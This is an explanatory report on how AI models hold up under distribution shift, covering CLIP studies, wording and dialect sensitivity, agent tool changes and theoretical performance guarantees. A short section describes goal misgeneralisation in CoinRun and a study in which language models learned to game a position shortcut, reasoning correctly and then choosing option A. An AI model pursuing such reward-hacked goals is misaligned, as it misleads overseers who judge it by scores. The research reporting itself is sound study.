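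Weight averaging has lasted better than most earlier ideas. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) still describe SWAD as among the best-performing methods on DomainBed, five years after its publication. They add a technique that deletes weights that different training domains push in opposite directions. Deleting 40% of the weights this way slightly raised accuracy on unseen domains. However, most of this evidence comes from the same five image datasets, and part of the gain may depend on large-scale pretraining. SWAD is still easy for a provider to try, since it needs no group labels and doesn't slow down the finished model. If "as resilient as possible" is read as requiring easy improvements, a provider that hasn't tried SWAD might have to explain why.

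GroupDRO's gains have also held up where developers know the groups and have enough cases in each. Careful comparisons on realistic data keep finding that ERM does about as well as IRM or feature alignment, so they don't support the claim that either method prepares a model for an unfamiliar hospital.

Variety in the training data matters more than the choice between these methods. The motor dataset has four operating conditions. When trained on three of them, the methods averaged between 69% and 78% on the fourth. When trained on only one, no method scored above about 18% on the most difficult of the others.

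## Do larger models and larger training sets remove the problem?

Web-scale pretraining can remove a distribution shift by including the new kind of input in the training data, but it may not make a model better at coping with shifts that its data don't cover. A developer trains a general model on hundreds of millions of pictures or documents from the internet, then adapts it to a task. The appeal is that if training on three operating conditions works better than training on one, training on nearly everything should work better still. For example, cartoon cats are a shift for a classifier trained only on photographs of cats, but a model trained on the web has thousands of them in its training data.

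The first strong evidence came in 2021 from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training makes a picture's list similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP picks the caption whose list is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot use, because it needs no labelled examples of lemons.

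Most classifiers trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP was also the first model with substantial effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the original test set predicts) on a range of natural shifts.

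### What made CLIP more robust?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions used in training, the captions used for classifying, and the training objective.

To isolate the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on these pictures with the text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The text added no effective robustness. In a second experiment, on 15 million captioned pictures, they trained a network on the images alone, then made labels by searching the captions for object names. This worked about as well as CLIP's method, without any language model. Earlier studies had ruled out dataset size alone as the explanation, because training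 on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

That left the variety of the pictures as the main cause. Captions helped only indirectly, by letting OpenAI use pictures that nobody had labelled. The networks in the Flickr experiment were weak, reaching at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison is less informative about strong models. Still, the finding fits the results from training on several domains. A provider that trains on X-rays gains more by adding a new kind of X-ray than by adding another 100,000 of the kind it already has.

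### Fine-tuning can undo the gain

Companies usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means they continue training it on data from their own task. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), a large CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet and averages 73.3% on five shifted versions of it. Fine-tuning the model's last layer on ImageNet raises its ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowers its average on the shifted versions to 71.8%.

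Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in the fine-tuning settings could alter robustness considerably, and that ordinary accuracy didn't reveal which settings were best. More aggressive fine-tuning raised accuracy on the target data but could greatly reduce accuracy under shift, so a developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy won't notice the loss.

Their remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the list of weights of the pretrained model, θ₁ the list after fine-tuning, and α a number between 0 and 1, the new model has the weights:

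θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Averaging the two models works because the second started from the first, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives one that is no better than an untrained network. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when the developer knows nothing about the coming shift. On the five ImageNet shifts, the method, WiSE-FT, beat earlier approaches by 4 to 6 points and also improved accuracy on ordinary data. On the satellite and wildlife images from WILDS, it beat plain fine-tuning by 3.5 and 6.2 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary data by at most 0.3 points.

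Like SWAD, the method requires little extra computation and doesn't slow down the finished model. But a provider needs both sets of weights, so it can't use the method on a model it can access only through another company's servers.

### CLIP trained only on photographs

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to varied training data, but not to any particular feature of those data. CLIP may have learned from varied photographs what a dog looks like in general, and so been able to recognise a drawing of one, or it may have seen many drawings of dogs during training. In an earlier study, CLIP still did well after training pictures that closely resembled the test pictures were removed, but this left all the other drawings in the training set.

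Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole category. They started from LAION-200M, a public collection of about 200 million captioned web pictures with near-duplicates removed. They hand-labelled 19,000 of its pictures and 12,000 from common test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. A picture counted as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in sketches, paintings and clip art. Collages and pictures of text counted as ambiguous.

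They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the validation pictures assigned to a category belonged there. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. At least 7.9% of LAION-200M were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The earlier study's cleaned dataset still contained more than 10 million renditions. Many standard test sets also mixed natural pictures with renditions, so the team made clean versions.

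Finally, they trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million pictures each and compared their accuracy on the clean tests:

| Training pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. The ratio between the first and last models stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more photographs didn't close the gap. The model trained only on photographs was as robust as ordinary CLIP to shifts between kinds of photograph, such as odd backgrounds and viewpoints, but much less robust to drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data creates an "illusion" of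 generalisation to new domains.

The word is a little strong, because the model did learn something about drawings from photographs. Its accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The experiment covers one kind of shift and one small version of CLIP, and its largest training set is about a seventh the size of the original. The team argues that the steady ratio should hold at larger scales, which is plausible but untested. But the strict thresholds still let some wrongly sorted pictures through. Any renditions among them would have helped the photograph-only model, so the real gap may be wider.

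A high score on a supposedly out-of-distribution test can come from generalisation or from training data that already covered the test conditions. The difference doesn't matter to a shop that only wants to sort drawings, but it does matter to a provider who uses the score as evidence about other conditions. CLIP's success with sketches is weak evidence of how it will perform on images from a new type of scanner, because the web is full of sketches and contains few such scans.

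Researchers have been slow to change how they report results in response to this finding. Sazdar and colleagues cite it as a sign that generalisation to new domains remains unsolved. But *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still presents a CLIP-based method's results on PACS and similar datasets as performance on unseen domains. The method uses no labelled pictures from those datasets, but CLIP's training data probably included pictures from the same domains.

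### Do large models hold up as well as people?

The same problem affects ImageNet-C, the standard test with blur, noise and fog, because web data contain many blurred and noisy pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds a picture from smaller pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. Because LAION is public, the team could check that the distortions were unusual. By a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40.

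They tested 58 models and 19 people, who sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models were far ahead of the best person on stickers, overlaid shapes and uneven brightness, and about level on the other three distortions, though people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at such tasks. This is good evidence that large models have become more robust, not merely more familiar with the tests.

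A large model can outperform people and still fail any reasonable limit on how much its performance may drop when pictures are distorted. One of the large CLIP models that Li and colleagues tested was right on 99.8% of clean pictures but averaged about 57% over the six distortions, a drop of more than 40 points. The distorted pictures still contained enough information to do better, since the same model reached about 88% after fine-tuning on the distortions.

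The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people separately for each distortion, and the people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Models and people made different mistakes. This may help a hospital that relies on a doctor to catch the software's errors, but the doctor will find it harder to guess when the software is wrong.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, complicate testing further. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that the severity of a corruption doesn't predict how difficult it is for the model, so a provider can't assume that a model that copes with the heaviest blur will also cope with lighter blur. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 such models and found that mild corruption could raise accuracy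 while making the models' confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

### Changes of wording

People can phrase the same request to a language model in countless ways, and no test set covers them all. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested the common view that sufficiently large models are no longer sensitive to wording. It altered the questions in well-known benchmarks without changing the right answers. For each type of change, it recorded the largest fall in accuracy and averaged it over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

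Typos and spacing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Size helped only a little with these errors. In the Qwen family, the loss shrank from 9.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters to 7.5 for one with 32 billion. Size made a bigger difference when meaningless characters, such as spaces or quotation marks, were added before and after the question. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost 21.6 points and the version with 70 billion lost 10.5, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each lost less than 2.

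Rephrasing the question did little harm to most models, though GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Romanou and colleagues caution that the new versions may be tidier and easier because another language model wrote them. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and both commercial models now have successors. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also suggests that models cope well with rephrasing. It checked how four models set priorities on 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts and detected no reliable change.

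Agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, seem to be more sensitive. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) studied email assistants built on GPT-5.6 Terra in *Lost in the Request*. They rewrote each request in several styles and used a rule-based program to imitate varieties of English. An indirect version of "send Priya the budget" might be "Priya still doesn't seem to have the budget". The table shows scores for the original requests and the change in points for some of the variants.

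| Request | Questions about old emails | ToolTalk (conversations with tools) | WorkBench (office tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

(The changes for casual requests could be due to chance, as could the one for formal questions about emails, the one for Indian English on WorkBench and those for Nigerian English on the two agent tests.)

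The assistants mostly failed by leaving out steps that the request required, rather than by taking wrong ones. These omissions are easy to miss because the assistant still replies fluently. Some of the loss may reflect real ambiguity, since a hint is a weaker instruction than a command. However, two team members independently checked 120 of the rewritten requests and agreed every time on whether the meaning was preserved.

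### Dialects

The dialect results matter for high-risk systems, such as tools that sort job applications, because people who write in a nonstandard dialect may belong to a legally protected group. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on questions they had answered correctly in standard American English. When the same questions were in Singaporean or African American English, accuracy was 5 to 16 points lower on one benchmark and 7 to 20 points lower on another. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because the test included only questions the models had already answered correctly, so accuracy couldn't rise.

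The study also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Perplexity rose sharply for the dialect versions, most of all for Singaporean English, which also had the largest drop in accuracy. This supports the idea that models do worse on dialects because they were trained on less dialect text. But most of the models were small or old, and like the email study, this one used converted text rather than writing by real speakers.

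### Changes of date and document type

Users mostly ask about the present, but training data always come from the past. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that web text changes steadily in length, grammar and subject. Part of this change comes from how people collect the text. The sharpest change came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages, widened its coverage and the number of websites in some training sets doubled or tripled.

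To measure the effect on models, they trained small language models on text from one year at a time. If L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is:

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

The excess loss grew with the gap between the two years. It was greater on later text, which deployed models always have to handle, than on earlier text.

In finished products, how scores change with a document's date depends on the kind of document. Two GPT-5.6 models were worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers, but better at answering questions about more recent news articles. An average over all years hides both trends. Across 19 open models and 12 datasets, including patents, court opinions and medical abstracts, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did.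 Providers should therefore report the dates of their test documents as well as their type.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which studies questions about statutes, describes earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable, but their performance often declined faster on questions about the time after their release.

### Changes of tools and tasks

The software an agent calls may get new names, rules or error messages, which are changes an ordinary classifier doesn't face. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to use tools in a simulated environment until it was almost perfect. They then changed the environment, for example by renaming tools with random codes, or by making a tool multiply by 0.1 instead of 0.5 and updating its description to match.

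Both kinds of agent did worse after the changes. Those trained to imitate worked examples tended to keep using the names and sequences they had memorised. Those trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards for success, interpreted the tool descriptions better but often failed to detect that a task had become impossible. Adding errors and renamed tools to the worked examples helped, and *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) likewise found that training in several environments improved performance in new ones.

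Small drops in accuracy per step add up over a long task. If a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 82% of its tasks. If a software update lowers the success rate per step to 95%, the agent completes only 36%. In practice the steps aren't independent, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees next. A provider should measure the drop over whole tasks, because a test of single steps would show a loss of 4 percentage points.

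### What does "out-of-distribution" mean when the training data are secret?

An input is out-of-distribution relative to a particular training set. Researchers could check LAION-C and the rendition datasets against LAION because anyone can inspect LAION. Outsiders can't run this check on most commercial models, whose makers don't publish the training data. A general list of sources wouldn't be enough, because finding the 16 million renditions in LAION-200M required a specially trained classifier.

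Testers often resort to treating everything dated after a model's training cutoff as new. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check whether citations are genuine, shows how uncertain this is. For some models, it could only infer the cutoff from the release date. For Anthropic's models, it used the date up to which the company considers the model's knowledge reliable, which differs from the date when the training data end. Papers from 2024 and 2025 were therefore more unfamiliar to some models than to others. Even so, four models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged genuine citations at rates 35 to 62 points higher when the cited papers were recent.

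*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and found that accuracy was steadily lower for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. This is probably because people have had less time to quote and discuss recent guidelines, so fewer copies reach the training data. Even when the cutoff is known, a model's accuracy may be almost as low on a guideline from shortly before it as on one from after it.

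A provider that builds a high-risk system on another company's model remains responsible for robustness under Article 15. Suppose its tool for sorting job applications does well on CVs from Germany and France. The provider can't tell whether the model has learned to read CVs in general or has seen many German and French ones, so it has little basis for expecting the tool to do as well in Malta or Estonia.

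The provider can still define its own domain of use, as the draft ISO/IEC standard requires, and test every important part of it, whether or not the model's makers would consider that part familiar. The test data should be recent and unpublished, because public benchmarks may be in the training set. This is more work than relying on the model's published scores, and it means giving up one advantage of a general-purpose model, that somebody else has already tested it.

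### Capable systems with the wrong aim

In the failures described so far, a system becomes less competent under shift. A system can also stay competent but pursue the wrong aim. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by rewarding it for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, a kind of failure the paper calls goal misgeneralisation.

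Learning to go right instead of to get the coin is a form of shortcut learning, since both earn the same reward throughout training. Researchers can't detect this fault from the success rate alone. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the fault still got the coin in 59% of the test levels, which might suggest that it was partly competent at collecting coins. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. The researchers had to watch the agent run past coins to see what it was doing.

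Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced a similar fault in language models by training them on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled. The accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31%, close to guessing among four options, and it chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%. A tester who saw only the accuracy would mistake this preference for A for a loss of mathematical ability.

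Some models still did the sums correctly but then chose A. One Qwen model did this on 66% of the questions when another language model judged its written reasoning, but on only 19% according to a simpler check of the final number. Larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, but size didn't reliably predict which models would resist it.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Repairing a model that has already learned the wrong goal is harder. When Mishra and colleagues continued training on shuffled answers, some models recovered on mathematics but kept choosing A on questions about other subjects. A provider that retests only the task it has repaired would miss these remaining errors.

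## Can performance under an unforeseen shift be guaranteed?

No training method can guarantee good performance on an arbitrary new distribution. Suppose a model sorts X-rays into two classes, and a new scanner produces X-rays unlike any in the training data. Two worlds fit everything the developer has seen:

- In world 1, a rule f gives the right label for every X-ray, old or new.
- In world 2, f gives the right label for every old X-ray and the wrong label for every new one.

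The training data are the same in both worlds, so any method produces the same model in both. Each answer the model gives for a new X-ray is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on new X-rays in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Unlabelled X-rays from the new scanner are also the same in both worlds, so only labels for them could be used to distinguish the two.

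World 2 is far-fetched. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, remark that if the true labels were always the worst possible ones, models would score exactly 0% under shift, which hardly ever happens. But a guarantee still needs an assumption that rules out world 2, and it is hard to find one that is both believable and strong enough to give a useful bound.

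Assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee performance. World 2 satisfies this assumption, since every X-ray there has one fixed label and only the mix of X-rays changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) considers two further assumptions: that the old and new inputs are similar, and that some classifier in the developer's class of models does well on both. It proves that covariate shift and only one of these can't guarantee success for any algorithm that has no labels from the new domain.

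### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known positive result turns similarity and the existence of a good shared classifier into numbers. It comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a two-class task, a source domain S with labels, a target domain T without them, and a model h from a given class:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

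Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates in the two domains. The distance d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between S and T in how often any two models from the class disagree with each other. Measuring it requires no labels, because the models are compared only with each other. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors in S and T for the best joint classifier, the single model that makes this sum smallest.

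The error of h in T is at most the error of the best joint classifier in T plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree in T. That rate is at most ½ d higher in T than in S. In S, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities proves the bound.

If a model has 5% error at the old hospital, ½ d is 4% and λ is 3%, its error at the new hospital is at most 12%. The bound is informative in cases like this, where models in the class can barely distinguish the two domains and one model works well in both. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if both domains share one true labelling rule and the class contains that rule.

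Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the target domain, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that a developer with enough labels to do so wouldn't need to transfer a model. Yet λ accounts for all the concept shift. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the pictures stay the same and d is zero, but any model's error rates before and after the swap add up to 100%, so λ is 1.

The bound easily becomes vacuous, meaning that it is no better than guessing, which for two classes is an error of 50% or more. Developers approximate d by training a classifier to tell the domains apart, and the more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify hospitals, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. For a class of models that includes this network, ½ d is at least 0.998, so the bound permits almost any error.

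Ben-David and colleagues met the same problem with Amazon reviews, which simple linear models had to classify as positive or negative. When they trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on clothing, the distance term alone was well above ½. The full bound also contains a term for limited data. If v is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the class of models is), m the number of unlabelled examples from each domain and 1 − δ the desired confidence, that term is:

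4 √( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

Ben-David and colleagues' models had a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews per domain and 95% confidence, the term comes to about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take some 420 million reviews per domain. They therefore used the theory to compare sources rather than to certify models. More distant sources did lead to higher error, as the theory predicted.

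The bound also inspired DANN and similar methods, which reduce d by making the features look alike in every domain. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the features are aligned and the source error is low, but the model still does poorly in the target domain. This can happen with the pneumonia data. A model with aligned features reports pneumonia in the same share of X-rays at Mount Sinai and the NIH, but the labelled shares differ by 33 points. Its error rates at the two sites must therefore add up to at least 33 points, so alignment has removed d but raised λ.

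### Do such bounds work for neural networks?

Breitholtz and Johansson (*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, 2023) reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. Most of the bounds contained a term, such as λ or a distance, that nobody can calculate for a neural network. They tested four promising bounds on images of digits and chest X-rays.

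The X-ray task was deliberately easy. The source domain was one public collection plus 20% of another, and the target was the rest of the second collection, so every kind of X-ray in the target also occurred in the source. All four bounds were still above 1.

Most of the excess came from a penalty for how far training moves the network's weights from a reference point. If the developer chooses the reference before seeing any data, the penalty is enormous. Breitholtz and Johansson instead trained briefly on part of the data, used the resulting weights as the reference, and computed the bound on the remaining data. Some of the bounds then became informative. The tightest one that a developer could compute without target labels relies on importance weights:

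error in T = average over S of w(x) · (error on x), where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

An X-ray that is three times as common at the new hospital gets a weight of three. The formula holds only under covariate shift and only if every X-ray that can occur in T can also occur in S. The weights also increase the penalty for limited data. In the X-ray task, the largest weight was about 11, which made that penalty about 11 times as large.

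This is the most encouraging result for neural networks, but it is far from a certificate. The experiments assumed that the importance weights were known exactly and mostly used images of 32 by 32 pixels. The guarantee also covers the average performance of many randomly perturbed copies of a network, rather than the single network a hospital would install. Breitholtz and Johansson also note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. If that assumption fails, reweighting can do harm. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* describes pairs of tasks that look identical to the developer, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly damages it in the other.

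### A critic in place of the worst case

Rosenfeld and Garg obtain better numbers by giving up the worst case. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the original model in S and disagree with it in T. If a simple critic can do both, the original model may well be wrong in T, because a rule that fits the old data contradicts it there. If no simple critic can, a high error is less likely. With h′ as the critic, the bound is:

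ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + (disagreement of h and h′ in T) − (disagreement of h and h′ in S) + sampling term

Suppose an X-ray model has an 8% error rate at the old hospital, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of X-rays there and on 20% at the new one. The bound is then 25% plus the sampling term. With 2,000 X-rays from each hospital and 99% confidence, that term is about 7.6 points, so the bound is roughly 33%.

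The bound assumes that the true labels disagree with the model no more than the critic does. This excludes world 2 unless a simple rule could produce it. On 11 image datasets, the bound held in 99% of the comparisons, while four earlier methods that estimate error without labels predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 12% to 30%. But the average gap between predicted and true error was larger for the bound, at 15 points compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods.

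The exception was models trained with DANN or a similar method, for which the bound held only 75% of the time. Such training makes the domains hard to distinguish, which stops the critic from disagreeing with the model in one domain while agreeing with it in the other. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound's accuracy depends critically on how well the developer can estimate the critic's disagreement. If the critic is weaker than the best available one, the bound is too low.

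Rosenfeld and Garg's method also needs unlabelled inputs from the new domain. A hospital could use the method when installing the model, but the provider can't use it to guarantee performance at hospitals it hasn't yet identified.

### Guarantees over a stated set of shifts

Before a sale, a provider can instead state which shifts its promise covers. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set U:

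minimise over f: max over Q in U of E_Q[ loss(f(x), y) ]

E_Q is the average under distribution Q. If the largest average loss over the distributions in U is at most X, the model's average loss is at most X under any distribution in U. GroupDRO is the special case in which U contains all mixtures of some known groups. The usefulness of the guarantee depends on U, and there is no neutral way to choose U.

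One option is for U to include every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If U contains every distribution within a distance of 0.03, a model with 5% error on the training distribution has at most 8% error on any distribution in U. But if a network can distinguish two hospitals' data almost perfectly, the distance between their distributions is nearly 1, and a set large enough to include the second hospital includes nearly every other distribution too.

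Another option is to protect every subgroup above a certain size. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 patients, an average error of 5%. A subgroup of 100 patients, 10% of the total, could contain all 50 errors, so its error rate could be 50%. In general, if the average error is e and the subgroup's share of cases is a:

worst possible subgroup error = min(1, e / a)

A guarantee that covers every subgroup is far weaker than the average error suggests. If the average error is 5%, the error in a subgroup that makes up 5% of patients could be as high as 100%. To guarantee at most 5% error in every subgroup that makes up 10% of patients, the provider would need to reduce the average error from 5% to 0.5%.

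The worst subgroup consists of the patients the model gets wrong, plus some others. No hospital selects its patients that way, but real groups can come close. For example, the model that recognised collapsed lungs by their chest tubes made errors that were concentrated among untreated patients.

A provider can get a stronger guarantee by naming the groups in advance. If the error is at most 8% for every combination of age band and scanner type, it is at most 8% for any mixture of those groups. This guarantee covers a hospital with older patients, but not a scanner that nobody tested. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) mentions earlier work that likewise restricts the new domain to mixtures of the observed ones.

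### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction promises something different. Instead of one diagnosis, the system returns a set of diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It works with any trained model and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect n labelled cases that the model didn't train on, the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
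3. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 cases, this is the 900th.
4. For a new patient, return every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, their score is equally likely to fall at any position among the others, so it is within the threshold at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model returns larger sets. But the 90% is an average over patients, so the 10% of misses could all fall on one subgroup and leave it with no coverage.

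Under a shift, the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere among the calibration scores. Suppose 80% of the calibration patients are under 60, and the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of them but only 70% of older patients. Average coverage is 90%, but it drops to 75% at a new hospital where 80% of patients are over 60.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* how to restore the coverage guarantee. Each calibration case receives a weight in proportion to w(x), the same ratio as in importance weighting, and the threshold becomes the 90% point of the weighted scores. (The new patient also receives a weight, which is attached to an infinitely high score.) In the example, each younger patient counts as a quarter of a case and each older patient as four cases, so the threshold rises enough to make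 average coverage at the new hospital at least 90%. Weighting makes the threshold less precise. By a common rule of thumb, the 999 weighted cases give only about as much precision as 307 unweighted ones.

The correction is exact only if the provider knows w(x) and the shift is purely a covariate shift. For other cases, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) derived a limit on the damage in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. In the simplest case, where all calibration cases come from one distribution and the new patient from another at total variation distance D:

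coverage ≥ 90% − D

When D is 0.05, coverage is still guaranteed to be at least 85%, but when D is near 1, as between the two hospitals in the pneumonia study, no coverage is guaranteed. Only changes in the scores affect coverage, so X-rays that look different but are no harder for the model reduce it only slightly. However, a provider can't check whether the scores have changed without the true diagnoses, because the scores depend on them. Barber, Candès and colleagues also let the user give more weight to calibration cases likely to resemble the new one, such as recent patients. This helps more with gradual drift than with a sudden change of scanner.

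### What can the training hospitals promise?

Dwork and colleagues instead seek a relative guarantee. They consider a developer that has data from k well-equipped hospitals and wants to serve rural hospitals from which it has none. They assume nothing about how the rural hospitals resemble the others, which makes an absolute guarantee impossible.

They assume that some classifier in the developer's class has an error of at most α at every training hospital. They then choose a somewhat higher limit β and collect all the classifiers with an error of at most β at every training hospital. Call this set F. The finished model f̂ has to satisfy, for every possible new hospital D:

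error of f̂ at D ≤ (highest error at D of any classifier in F) + ε

Here ε is a small allowance. Nobody can guarantee better performance than that of the worst member of F, because the training data give no reason to prefer one member to another. The guarantee is strong if the training hospitals are informative, because every member of F then does well at the new hospital, and weak otherwise.

Colored MNIST shows how weak the guarantee can be. With β at 25%, the shape rule and the colour rule both belong to F, because neither is wrong more often than that in training. In the test environment the colour rule is wrong 90% of the time, so the guarantee permits an error of at least 90%. A provider also can't compute the right-hand side in advance, since it depends on the new hospital. The result gives developers a goal, but not a figure to put in the instructions for use.

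Dwork and colleagues also work out how much labelled data is necessary. With v as the VC dimension and 1 − δ as the confidence, the number of labelled cases, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is:

β / (β − α)² · k · (v + log(1/δ))

Lowering β excludes more bad classifiers but requires more data. If α is 5%, reducing β from 10% to 6% multiplies the data needed by 15. The developer can reduce the data needed by letting F include classifiers that exceed β at a fraction γ of the training hospitals, which replaces k in the formula with 1/γ. With 1,000 hospitals and γ at 1%, the developer needs about a tenth of the data. But a provider with five hospitals gains nothing, because 1% of five is less than one hospital. The larger F also weakens the guarantee.

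Labelled cases from the new hospital don't reduce the worst-case requirement either, unless there are enough to train a model from scratch. They are still very useful for testing, because about 140 are enough to measure an error rate near 10% to within 5 percentage points, however complex the model is.

Stronger guarantees are possible if the training hospitals are a random sample from a population of hospitals. Dwork and colleagues show that, with enough training hospitals, every classifier in F does well at all but a small share of that population. The same idea applies to testing a finished model. If the model passes at all of 10 randomly chosen hospitals, the provider can be 95% confident only that it would fail at no more than 26% of hospitals in the population. Lowering that figure to under 5% requires testing at 59 hospitals without a failure. Few providers choose their test hospitals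 at random, and results from university hospitals are weak evidence of how a model will perform at rural clinics.

Other theory from 2026 also needs an assumption about how old and new domains are related. Jiang and colleagues prove a guarantee for their LADDER method by assuming that hospitals with similar-looking images diagnose in similar ways. Even then, part of the error shrinks only as the training hospitals cover more of the range of possible image styles. If style varies along five dimensions, halving that part of the error takes 32 times as many hospitals.

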